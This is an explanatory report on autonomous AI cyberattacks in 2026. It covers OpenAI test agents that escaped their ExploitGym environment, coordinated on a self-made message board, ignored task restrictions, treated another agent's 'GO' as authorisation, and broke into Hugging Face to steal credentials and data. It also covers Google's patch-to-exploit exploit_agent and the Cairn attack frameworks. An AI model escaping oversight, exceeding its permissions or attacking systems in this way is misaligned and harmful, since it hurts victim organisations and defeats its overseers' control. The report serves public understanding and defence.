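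Some agents did reason that way, but Wijk and colleagues found that learning about the grader was a more important motive than stealing solutions, since many agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution. This explanation is more reliable than OpenAI's preliminary one because Wijk and colleagues could examine the agents' reasoning.

The agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained the string, so they could have passed by submitting the strings they already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the whole effort did not improve the agents' scores.

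### Five days in July

On 8 and 9 July, agents got out of the test environment by exploiting flaws in software that connected it to the internet.

One of them then took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. The application ran CyberGym, a test related to ExploitGym, and the agent searched it for a solution that an earlier run might have left. It found nothing useful, but the application became a base for attacking other systems.

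On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts could upload files, then shared the credentials with the other agents.

The break-in began early on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's servers automatically process the datasets that users upload, and an agent uploaded one designed to make the servers disclose private files, including credentials. That afternoon, agents used a second flaw in the same process to run their own commands on a server. By midnight they had full control of at least one machine and a credential for the system that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, the groups of servers that run its service. Less than 13 hours after the first command, they had administrator-level access to several clusters.

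On 12 July, the agents began copying out private data. They took a 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account. They also encrypted a smaller private archive, split it into five parts and uploaded it to a public dataset on Hugging Face.

On 13 July, the agents altered a private code repository and proposed adding the change to Hugging Face's software. The proposal was closed without the change reaching any product. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the same day.

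Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, counts 17,613 recorded actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks them down by day.

| Date | Recorded actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Setting up a base outside OpenAI |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Moving into Hugging Face's clusters |
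| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Theft, lasting access and clean-up |

More than a quarter of the actions therefore took place before the agents entered the production systems. The total is also incomplete, because Hugging Face counted only the actions it could recover using the agents' logs on a code sandbox. The company explains this in the extract from its timeline that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

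### What the agents took

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models, datasets and applications on its site, or with the software packages it publishes. It was still checking whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data.

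OpenAI's 26 August technical report describes a deeper intrusion. The agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging service. GPT-5.6 agents also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset, where other people could have found it.

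Outside researchers later studied the traces the agents had left in public. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that agents searched the company's Slack, its internal messaging service, for information about their test.

During the incident, the agents also entered one account on each of four other outside services, using exposed credentials. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read the contents of the other two.

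In these accounts, the agents gained extensive access but destroyed little. Hugging Face lost control of private data and had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace its credentials. A criminal with the same access could have demanded a ransom or tried to tamper with models that other people download. The agents were looking for information about a test, which probably limited the harm.

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI did not recognise its own agents. The next day, it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to agents that were attacking its own research systems and had gained administrator access to a cluster. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation. On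 20 July, the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same attack.

### How the agents shared the work

The agents communicated through a message board they improvised on an internal OpenAI service. An agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 started it on the evening of 8 July by asking for help with an impossible task. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

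A second agent, which Wijk and colleagues call PHASEONE[big], had the same task and a larger budget, and it took over much of the organising. It assigned hundreds of jobs, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents the researchers picked at random, nine had done work that originated with PHASEONE[big].

The agents also developed rules for shared work. They used words such as HOLD, STOP and VETO to avoid interfering with one another, and marked which agent owned a job. Some with little budget left agreed to risk failing their own task in an experiment that might help the other agents.

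Sharing results helped the agents attack Hugging Face, because each could build on the others' successes instead of having to complete every step itself. Agent 38148c, which had found the exposed credentials, later devised the malicious dataset. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to try it. A third agent, JAN183411, was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers and became one of the main coordinators.

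Some agents duplicated work or blocked one another. One complained that another's programs were holding up its own and that their operator had ignored requests to pause.

A few agents refused to take part. One saw that others were running commands on Hugging Face's machines, reasoned that this was "clearly unethical," and concluded, "We won't." But of the 533 agents that Wijk and colleagues identified as having been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it.

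Pressure from another agent could also overcome an agent's doubts. One agent stopped before running unauthorised code at Hugging Face because its instructions did not cover an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. The second agent had no authority to give that approval, whereas a person approved each break-in during the 2025 espionage campaign.

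### A model trained to persist

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, though OpenAI had turned off its cyber safeguards for the test. OpenAI describes the research model as similar in scale to Sol and "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work". OpenAI had also trained the model to collaborate with other agents.

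Training had sometimes rewarded the model for going outside the limits of a task. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the exercise, copied the original and received a reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the website did not allow, so it took control of the machine and changed the time. OpenAI later reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that this kind of probing had become more common as training went on.

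The habit of leaving messages also began in training. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began to reply.

In the July tests, the agents rarely gave up, and those that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. That fits the idea that persistence contributed to the attack. Persistence helps an agent with a difficult task, but if the task is impossible, the only approaches left to try may be ones it should not use.

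The effect of the special training is less clear. The research model's 95% share does not prove that it was more likely to attack than Sol, because the share also depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI started. Sol agents also joined the message board, and one reproduced the method for running commands on Hugging Face's servers. On 19 July, agents using a third model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra but with different final training, used material left from the earlier activity to regain administrator access to the internal service.

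OpenAI names three causes besides persistence: a tendency to cheat for rewards, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. To address persistence, it plans to reward models for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely. Simply making models less persistent would also make them worse at long, legitimate tasks.

### The dispute over "rogue"

The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes the agents as having gone "rogue". The word fits because no person ordered the attack, and because some agents continued even though they knew they lacked permission. One noted that using a leaked credential against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then went back to thinking about its goal.

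But "rogue" also suggests an AI pursuing its own aims, and most of what the agents did was for the test OpenAI had given them. Activity on the message board fell sharply after many of their runs ended. The best evidence of independent aims is OpenAI's finding that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group, though the group's main project was still cheating on ExploitGym.

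The computer scientist Alan Woodward takes nearly the opposite view, that the AI did what it was asked to do, by cheating. This explains the agents' odd choice of target and their strong interest in the grader. It is less convincing as a description of what they were asked to do, because OpenAI told them to exploit a particular flaw and ruled out other methods. The agents discussed that restriction at length while looking for ways around it, so they had not misunderstood the task.

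Some security engineers see an ordinary failure of isolation, in which OpenAI ran dangerous software in an environment that could not contain it. OpenAI's own account gives them plenty of support:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, an alert led staff to ExploitGym agents that were misusing the internal service, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
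- On 5 July, after the service had failed, staff discovered that someone had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
- OpenAI had a system for monitoring agents' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

The agents also used methods common in human attacks, such as stolen credentials and lateral movement. Elastic, which sells security software, called the path through Hugging Face "familiar" and said its existing products already watch for such behaviour, though that is a claim about its own products.

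Poor isolation explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them looked for a way out or what they did afterwards. An ordinary program in the same environment would not have sought out Hugging Face. The agents also found previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, which were separate from OpenAI's test environment.

OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked computer systems outside the task during ExploitGym. In preliminary tests, the rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the instructions and harness of a public OpenAI product. This suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on how OpenAI had set up the test, which makes it hard to tell how much of the fault lay in the models and how much in the setup.

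OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. It expects other companies' models, including open-weight ones, to have similar abilities soon, and people could then use them for deliberate attacks. That concern is reasonable, but the phrase describes why the incident matters, not what caused it. It also draws attention to the whole industry and the future, although OpenAI itself missed several of the warnings. The phrase understates the harm as well, because a warning shot is meant to miss and the agents did break into Hugging Face.

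"Accidental attack", the term in the title of Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), may be a better description. OpenAI did not intend the attack, though the agents deliberately took the steps that made it up.

### The political and legal response

American politicians responded within days. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill cites the incident as an example and would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems. The Senate also held a hearing.

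California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta argues that this makes OpenAI a "public nuisance" under state law. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

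The lawsuit also covers incidents other than the Hugging Face attack. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), it alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give full details. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell how many of the incidents resembled the July attack and how many were minor.

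OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports published since July. The reports show considerable openness about this incident but do not address the complaint about the other incidents.

Bonta's case does not require the court to decide whether the agents were "rogue". If they acted against OpenAI's wishes, that supports the claim that its safeguards were inadequate, and if they only did what their training had encouraged, it was OpenAI that trained them.

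### The five questions

OpenAI set the objective, which was to pass ExploitGym, but the agents themselves chose Hugging Face as a target because they inferred that it might hold something useful. In the espionage campaign, people picked the organisations to attack, and in the six-hour credential theft, a person at least decided that there would be victims.

OpenAI's agents also chose all the sub-goals, including those that some agents assigned to others. The Tarn Freight agent set its own sub-goals too, but its attacker had named the company. OpenAI's agents started with a software exercise and reached another company's internal network.

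This incident provides the strongest evidence of adaptation so far. When the first malicious dataset could only disclose files, agents found another way to run commands. When network protections kept them from some of Hugging Face's code, they got in with stolen credentials for its private network, much as the Tarn Freight agent used the backup machine to get around the firewall. OpenAI's repairs in early July cleared the agents' message board, but by 8 July agents in new test runs had built another in a different way. OpenAI had trained those agents while the first board existed, so they may have learned to look for one.

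The agents' recorded actions averaged fewer than three a minute over the whole period and about five a minute on the busiest day, which is slower than the phrase "machine speed" suggests. They did move quickly through the network, and were copying out private data the day after they got in. Intruders in 2025 took about three days on average. Strictly speaking, there is no time from entry to objective, because nothing the agents took from Hugging Face helped them pass the test. The time from patch to exploit does not apply to the main break-in, which relied on flaws that Hugging Face did not yet know about.

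People trained the models, built the test, turned off the safeguards and restarted the evaluation after the July repairs, but they took no part in the attack itself, and nobody had to approve its steps. OpenAI also supplied computing power that few criminals could afford, enough to run tens of thousands of agents, some of which were allowed an exceptionally large amount of reasoning. An attacker who wanted to repeat the operation would have to pay for that computing power or, like the credential thief, use a victim's.

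## An automated system that turns patches into attacks

On 16 November 2026, Google reported that someone had set up an AI system, exploit_agent, to break into websites unattended. These attacks were intended, unlike the one on Hugging Face, which nobody ordered OpenAI's agents to carry out. Exploit_agent watches for security patches, works out which flaws they repair and attacks sites that have not installed them.

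Google Threat Intelligence Group titled its report *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, and a shorter Google post had an even bolder title, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026). There is good evidence that the system existed and that its operator had victims, but much less evidence about how often its exploits worked.

### Why a patch reveals a flaw

Anyone who compares a program's code before and after a patch can see what the vendor changed. Suppose a museum's ticketing software lets customers download their invoices, and an update adds a check that the person requesting an invoice is the customer it belongs to. Anyone who sees the new check can infer that the old version gave any invoice to anyone who requested it, even if the vendor never described the flaw.

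Real updates are harder to read because they often mix a security fix with many unrelated changes. Finding the fix used to take a specialist's time, but a language model can read all the changes for little money.

In *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, Riley (2026) reports Google's view that attackers may find it more efficient to use models on n-days than to hunt for zero-days, because a patched flaw gives them limited material to examine. An attacker reading a security patch knows there was a flaw and roughly where it was, while one hunting for a zero-day may search a whole program and find nothing.

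An early experiment, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), shows how much such a hint can help. It tested a GPT-4 agent against 15 known flaws in real software. The agent exploited 13 of them (87%) when given the public description of each flaw, but only one (7%) without the descriptions. A patch is a less explicit hint than a written description, but models have improved greatly since GPT-4.

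The disadvantage of attacking a patched flaw is that fewer potential victims remain as people update. Suppose that 10,000 websites run a vulnerable program and that each day a tenth of those still exposed install the fix. An exploit that is ready after one day can reach 9,000 sites. After two weeks about 2,300 remain, and after 30 days about 420. An attacker who cuts the time needed to build an exploit from two weeks to one day therefore gets nearly four times as many potential victims.

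### From a new patch to an attempted break-in

Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes exploit_agent as several AI agents linked together. They use both leading commercial models and models hosted locally. In outline, the system works as follows:

1. It continuously compares the code of widely used web applications before and after each patch.
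2. When a fix appears, it infers which flaw the change repairs.
3. It drafts an exploit for that flaw.
4. It runs the exploit automatically.

In the 2025 espionage campaign, a person had to approve each break-in. exploit_agent has no such step.

Its task was harder than ExploitGym in one respect, because exploit_agent had to work out the flaw from the patch, while ExploitGym tells the agent which flaw to use. It was probably easier in another, because many flaws in web applications need only a carefully chosen request to the site, whereas the browser and operating-system flaws in ExploitGym usually require the attacker to take control of a computer's memory. A system like this might therefore work fairly well without the best models.

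### What was on the server

Google found exploit_agent on an exposed staging server, a machine where an attacker keeps tools and stolen data during an operation. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords, exploring internal networks and installing webshells. A webshell is a small program hidden on a web server that lets an attacker keep sending the server commands after the break-in. One script deleted webshells left by rival attackers, which suggests the operator expected to reach sites that others had already broken into.

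Comments in the code were in Russian. One, in a configuration file, was an instruction to enter the access keys for the system's AI models "right here, not in the chat". That sounds like a coding assistant's advice to its user, so an AI may have written part of the framework and used Russian because its user did.

The comments point to a Russian speaker, who may have developed the framework, operated it, or both, according to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026). But attackers often reuse each other's tools, and comments are easy to fake. Google did not name a group or a state.

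Data about victims suggested that the operator was most interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education. A system that depends on patches can attack only sites running the software it monitors, so the mix of sectors may partly reflect who used that software. The focus on France is harder to explain this way and was probably the operator's choice.

### Whether the exploits succeeded

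Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group who co-wrote the report, told Information Age that the attacker had automated the process through to exploiting flaws "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". Riley reports that data taken from victims was on the same server. So at least some of the attacks probably worked.

But the press accounts don't name a victim, give the number of successful break-ins, identify the flaws involved or link the stolen data to particular exploits. The operator also had password-guessing scripts, so some or all of the data could have come from guessed passwords. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology who was not involved in the research, described the system more cautiously, as one set up to get from a published fix to an "attempted break-in".

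Google may well have more evidence than it has released. According to Inside IT's *KI-Agent entwickelt Exploits erstmals voll automatisch* (2026), the report draws on Mandiant's work for hacked organisations, Google's tracking of attackers and its monitoring of its own platforms. A log showing one site's patch, the exploit that followed and the resulting theft would settle the question without exposing the victim.

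### The zero-day exploit of May 2026

Six months earlier, on 11 May, Google (2026) had reported an exploit for a flaw that had no patch to learn from. According to the business news site Verdict, Google had "high confidence" that an unidentified attacker had used an AI model to develop it. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) on an open-source, web-based tool for managing computer systems. Google's researchers found patterns in the code that are typical of a language model. This is reasonable evidence that an AI wrote the exploit, but it doesn't show how much a person helped to find the flaw.

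The attacker, a criminal, planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google discovered it first. Google wrote only that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack, though The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* concludes that Google stopped the attack before it started.

exploit_agent is not simply a more advanced version of this. The May attacker had the more valuable weapon, because nobody can install a fix that does not exist, but there is no sign that an AI was going to run the attack. exploit_agent works on flaws that vendors have already repaired, and its novelty is that it goes on to attack by itself.

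### How quickly a patch becomes an attack

The most important measure of speed for a system like exploit_agent is the time from patch to exploit. The press accounts don't give that time, but other cases from 2026 show how short it can be.

In late August, attackers exploited two zero-days in PaperCut, software that manages office printers. Riley reports that security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day of the flaws becoming public. Four days after disclosure, the security company GreyNoise was tracking a campaign that probably used exploits built with language models. The campaign went on to hit hundreds of organisations. In one case, the attackers gained administrator rights over the victim's whole Windows network within minutes of breaking in.

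*Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) cites an industry mean time to exploit of minus seven days, which means that attacks begin on average a week before a patch exists. This average combines zero-days with flaws that attackers exploit only after the patch. If attackers exploited one flaw 30 days before its patch and another 16 days after, the mean would also be minus seven. The average therefore doesn't show how quickly anyone can turn a patch into an attack, and exploit_agent can only work from a patch.

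The October 2026 flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, show that early signs of speed can be misleading. Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) explains that the two flaws were in PHP itself, so they could expose sites built with WordPress, Drupal, Joomla and other common software. PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October. Hundreds of purported exploits appeared within days, according to Otto, but most did not work and an AI had probably written them.

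Two days after the patch, Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, reported a sharp rise in attempted attacks. Dozens of experts said none had succeeded and most published exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. Google's John Hultquist had no evidence of widespread successful attacks, though he thought limited exploitation might already have begun.

Security companies also made mistakes in the rush. Sophos reported a successful attack and then retracted the claim. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, reported that an attacker had used the flaws to break into a European government agency, then apparently used an AI agent to reach password hashes and two-factor secrets within two hours. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026), Unit 42 later said it could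 not confirm that the attacker got in through these flaws.

Unit 42 did not withdraw its finding that an agent was probably involved. It based this finding partly on the commands, which labelled each section of their output in a way a model could easily read. The labels are suggestive, but people also label the output of ordinary scripts.

The PHP flaws are also a poor test of how fast attackers can learn from a patch, because technical details leaked before the patches were released. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that the first attempts came on 17 October, four days before the fixes, and that mass activity began shortly after the fixes. Some of the attempts came from botnets, networks of hijacked devices that attackers were running long before language models existed. None of the reports connects exploit_agent with the PHP flaws.

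AI had made it much faster to produce plausible-looking exploits, and the PaperCut case shows that it can also produce a working one within a day. If a system drafted exploits for 100 patches a month and only one in 20 worked, its operator would still get five working exploits each month.

### Giving up stealth for speed

A careful human attacker first tries an exploit on a private copy of the software, then uses it sparingly so that defenders don't notice and study it. An automated system could also test privately, but the public accounts of exploit_agent don't mention it doing so. If it instead tested each new exploit directly on a live site, every failure could have been logged.

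Otto describes such tools as giving up stealth for speed. An attacker with many interchangeable targets loses more by waiting than by being noticed, because more of the vulnerable sites install the patch every day.

Other attackers made the opposite choice with the same PHP flaws. The security company CYFIRMA found a suspected North Korean campaign that was checking 216 systems from 21 compromised machines. The Hacker News quotes CYFIRMA's chief executive, Kumar Ritesh, who said the scanning was "deliberately low-volume and paced" and that the operators abandoned a machine at the first sign of blocking. Alarms that go off after a certain number of requests would probably miss this scanning. The operators had picked their targets in advance, in government, finance, aviation and other sectors, so they had more to lose if one of them caught the scanning.

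Automation can be quiet. An operator can tell a program to scan slowly, for example. But agents have generally been poor at deciding for themselves when to be quiet, as the tests on practice networks showed. Google likewise found that unrestricted agent frameworks left an easily noticed trail.

### What "first" means

In July, Hugging Face had already described the break-in by OpenAI's agents as driven from start to finish by an AI. Whether Google's claim to have seen a first in November is true therefore depends on how broad the claim is.

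Vanderlee called exploit_agent the "first example that we identified" of a threat actor using language models to automate finding a flaw, writing the exploit and using it to get in. Her claim is narrower and more defensible than calling it the first attack with no human in the loop, since the Morris worm spread without a human operator in 1988. Calling it the "first AI attack with no human in the loop" would also be wrong, because nobody approved any of the steps at Hugging Face.

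| Case | Did a person intend the attack? | Who found the flaw? | Who launched the exploit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Yes | Claude | Claude, after a person approved |
| Zero-day exploit, May 2026 | Yes | Unclear, but probably with AI's help | Possibly nobody |
| OpenAI's test agents, July 2026 | No | The agents | The agents |
| exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | Yes | The system, from a patch | The system |

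The July incident differs from the exploit_agent case because OpenAI did not want its agents to attack anyone, while exploit_agent's operator built or installed a system for that purpose. Otto also distinguishes the July incident as an attack that did not appear to be aimed at specific targets. That isn't quite right, because OpenAI's agents singled out Hugging Face after inferring that it might hold records of their test.

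Google had seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines when it published its September report, so it found this one, or recognised what it was, in the next two months. The press accounts don't give the date when exploit_agent began running. Somebody else could have run a similar system earlier on a server that was not exposed, and not been identified.

The system may not be automated end to end. The automation clearly covers the route from a patch to an attempted break-in, but it is less clear whether the AI or the operator ran the scripts for exploring internal networks and installing webshells. If the operator ran them by hand, the AI carried out the initial access by itself but not the whole intrusion.

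### A pipeline or an agent

exploit_agent repeats the same sequence for every patch. A programmer could have fixed the order of its steps in advance, as the NYU team did with PromptLock, and an ordinary program can compare two files or run a finished exploit. The model is needed for the steps in between.

However, nobody could have written the model's answers in advance, because they depend on flaws that vendors had not yet disclosed when the operator set the system up. Unlike a worm, which carries a fixed set of exploits and becomes less useful as people install the patches, exploit_agent can gain a new exploit with each patch. At Tarn Freight, though, exploit_agent would have done no better than a worm, because the file-exchange server was already up to date.

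There may be more agency in the drafting step. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* describes how an agent can improve an exploit on its own, step by step, from an input that merely crashes a program to a complete attack. To do this, the agent has to set sub-goals, such as getting past a particular protection, and change them when an attempt fails. It is not clear whether exploit_agent revises its exploits this way or drafts each one once and runs it.

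A fixed pipeline may be more useful to a criminal than a more inventive agent. Heelan argues in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that exploit writing becomes industrial when an organisation is limited mainly by how many tokens it can use. For that to happen, an agent must be able to search for a solution with suitable tools and no human help. exploit_agent seems to be an early attempt at such a process, and its operator could make it much more productive by switching to a better model, without changing the steps.

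### The five questions

The operator set the goal of breaking into websites, and apparently limited it to French ones. The purpose is unknown. News, entertainment and university sites hold accounts that thieves can sell and are convenient places to plant malware or propaganda, but nobody has published evidence that the operator sold accounts or planted anything.

Whoever designed the framework set the main sub-goals. The AI had to identify each flaw and work out how to exploit it, which takes considerable skill but leaves little choice about what to do next. In July, OpenAI's agents chose their own sub-goals, which gave them far more freedom.

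No account describes exploit_agent changing its approach because a site blocked it. It does respond to vendors, since each patch leads to a new exploit, but its designer planned this response. Vanderlee said that agents now explore several attack paths and correct their own errors, though she was speaking about the wider trend rather than this system.

The system's speed has not been measured in any of the three senses. Running continuously with no approval step should shorten the time from patch to exploit, since the system could start on a patch released at any hour. But an exploit that fails is useless however quickly it was produced, so the share of exploits that worked is as important as the delay.

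People supplied the access keys, hosted some of the models and presumably chose which applications to watch. They may also have explored the compromised sites and used the stolen data. Once started, exploit_agent would run until somebody switched it off.

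## How widespread autonomous attacks are

Google found exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed. The discovery shows that somebody has built an unattended attack system, but not how many others exist. Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of cyberattacks that agents carry out.

It helps to separate three claims, because the evidence for them differs greatly:

- Attackers use AI. This is now common.
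- Attackers use agents. Investigators documented this repeatedly in the second half of 2026, in operations that breached more than 100 organisations.
- Agents attack unattended. A handful of cases show it happening, and in most of them it is unclear how much people still did.

News coverage often presents evidence for the first claim as if it supported the third.

### How judgements changed during 2026

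In the February 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues found growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI to assist their operations. They knew of no real attack that an AI had carried out from end to end. The 2025 espionage campaign did not qualify, since people approved its main steps.

Sandra Joyce, who heads Google's threat intelligence work, likewise said in April that fully agentic, mass-scale attacks had not yet been widely observed, but she expected them "very, very soon" (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*). Google had already seen attackers with HexStrike, a free tool that gives security testers many AI-assisted functions.

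In September, Google's John Hultquist told ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". This is a working assumption for defenders, not a measurement, and it covers any use of AI, not just autonomous attacks. Google still reported no fully autonomous attack pipelines that month.

The next two reports went further. On 30 October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised on stopping "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers who use ARTEX and similar agent frameworks. On 16 November, the group said in a headline that agentic activity had crossed "a significant threshold", and its report described exploit_agent.

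Attackers' methods changed over these months, but the verdicts were also about different things. The February one was about complete attacks, the April one about scale, and Hultquist's about AI of any kind. The February verdict no longer holds, because nobody approved any step of the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Joyce's verdict is harder to check, since nobody has defined how many attacks would count as "widely observed".

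### Attack frameworks that anyone can download

The spies who used Claude in 2025 had to build their own harness. A year later, an attacker could download one.

The best-documented example is Cairn, an open-source framework that security testers also use legitimately. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), an investigation for the security company NorForge, explains how it works. Each job is a project with a starting point and a goal. The agents record their discoveries and planned next steps, and post the discoveries on a board that every agent on the project can read. A person can also add hints to the board.

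Operators control Cairn through a web page, which some left unprotected. In September, Gambit Security found Cairn on a criminal's server. Another company, NorForge, then searched the internet for more installations and found over 20 open control panels that were probably malicious. Fourteen of them appeared to belong to one Chinese-speaking group, which had set up more than 1,100 attack projects. The group mainly targeted online shops and payment systems in the United States, Japan and Australia.

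These projects do not amount to 1,100 victims, because an attack can fail and several projects may involve the same company. In at least one project on the exposed panels, agents succeeded in planting a webshell on the site of a major American retailer.

Two other reports give results for Cairn:

- Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, attributes the hacking to at least three groups, who wanted lasting access and money.
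- Zorz (2026), in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, describes Chinese-speaking attackers who gained access or data at 10 of at least 19 targets.

The numbers cannot be added together, because the reports may describe some of the same operations. The second group's ten out of 19 is also hard to compare with the 2025 campaign's four out of about 30. "Access or data" may be an easier standard to meet than a confirmed intrusion, and the second group may have had weaker targets.

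Cairn is good evidence that attackers use agents, but weaker evidence that the agents work unattended, because a human operator supplies the target and the goal and can step in with hints at any time. Nobody has published figures on how often operators stepped in.

The largest group had partly automated even the choice of targets. Snorre quotes a typical instruction, which appears to come from a program that feeds jobs to the agents. It describes a batch of shopping sites in four countries, selected by number of visitors and already confirmed by software to accept orders. The operators may therefore have chosen only the criteria and let software find the companies. If they also left the agents alone afterwards, a large number of attacks were as unattended as exploit_agent's.

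Zorz (2026), in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*, reports a later case in which Cairn's agents exploited a zero-day in an AI application for medical imaging after a day of failed attempts. A human attacker might well have moved on to an easier target by then. The case would be even more significant if the agents found the flaw themselves during that day.

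Attackers also use frameworks other than Cairn. According to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026), the security company TrendAI analysed three campaigns, some autonomous and some only AI-assisted. The software divides its work among the 44 agents in the headline, but that number doesn't indicate how much the operators left to the software.

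In November, the security company ThreatBook withdrew the open-source version of CyberStrikeAI because hackers were abusing it. The withdrawal does not remove copies people already have, and *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that independent copies are still available.

Download counts for these frameworks would still be a bad measure of attacks, because professional testers appear to use them too. NorForge found a considerable number of panels that apparently belonged to such testers, who had left the panels open and exposed their clients' weaknesses.

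### Models without a provider to close the account

A framework also needs a model, and attackers who run an open-weight one have no account for a provider to close. Such models have quickly become capable. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement.

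Other organisations could not download Kimi K3.1 Pro until early November, so it cannot have caused the Cairn attacks that investigators had reported by October. Any effect it has on the number of attacks will appear in later reports.

Attackers have already used other models with public weights. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign in which Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 identified the model as DeepSeek and the harness as Hermes Agent. But attackers can also reach DeepSeek through an online service, so the model's name alone doesn't show that it was beyond anyone's control.

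### Cases without a denominator

No organisation can calculate what share of attacks involve agents. That would require counting all attacks, agentic or not, and each organisation sees only its own customers, users or honeypots.

Anthropic comes closest to publishing the share of attacks that are autonomous. In its study of accounts banned for misusing Claude, 6.5% used AI for lateral movement. The study leaves out attackers who used another model or none, and those Anthropic didn't catch. Lateral movement is also only a rough sign of an agent, since a person can ask a chatbot for advice on it.

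TechInformed reports that the security company CrowdStrike found attackers had exploited legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations. These were tools that attackers took advantage of, as the QUIETVAULT malware did with those it found on infected computers, so the figure does not show that agents attacked 90 organisations. It is also given without the total number of cases CrowdStrike handled, so the share could be large or tiny.

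Documented attacks using AI agents are few compared with ordinary attacks. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, described two ordinary attacks in its summary for August 2026. Hackers linked to Russia's Sandworm group posed as recruiters and IT firms and persuaded computer specialists to install a doctored version of a common networking program. North Korea's Lazarus group sent fake job offers to people in the defence industry. Neither method requires an agent, and a group whose fake job offers still work has little reason to change its methods.

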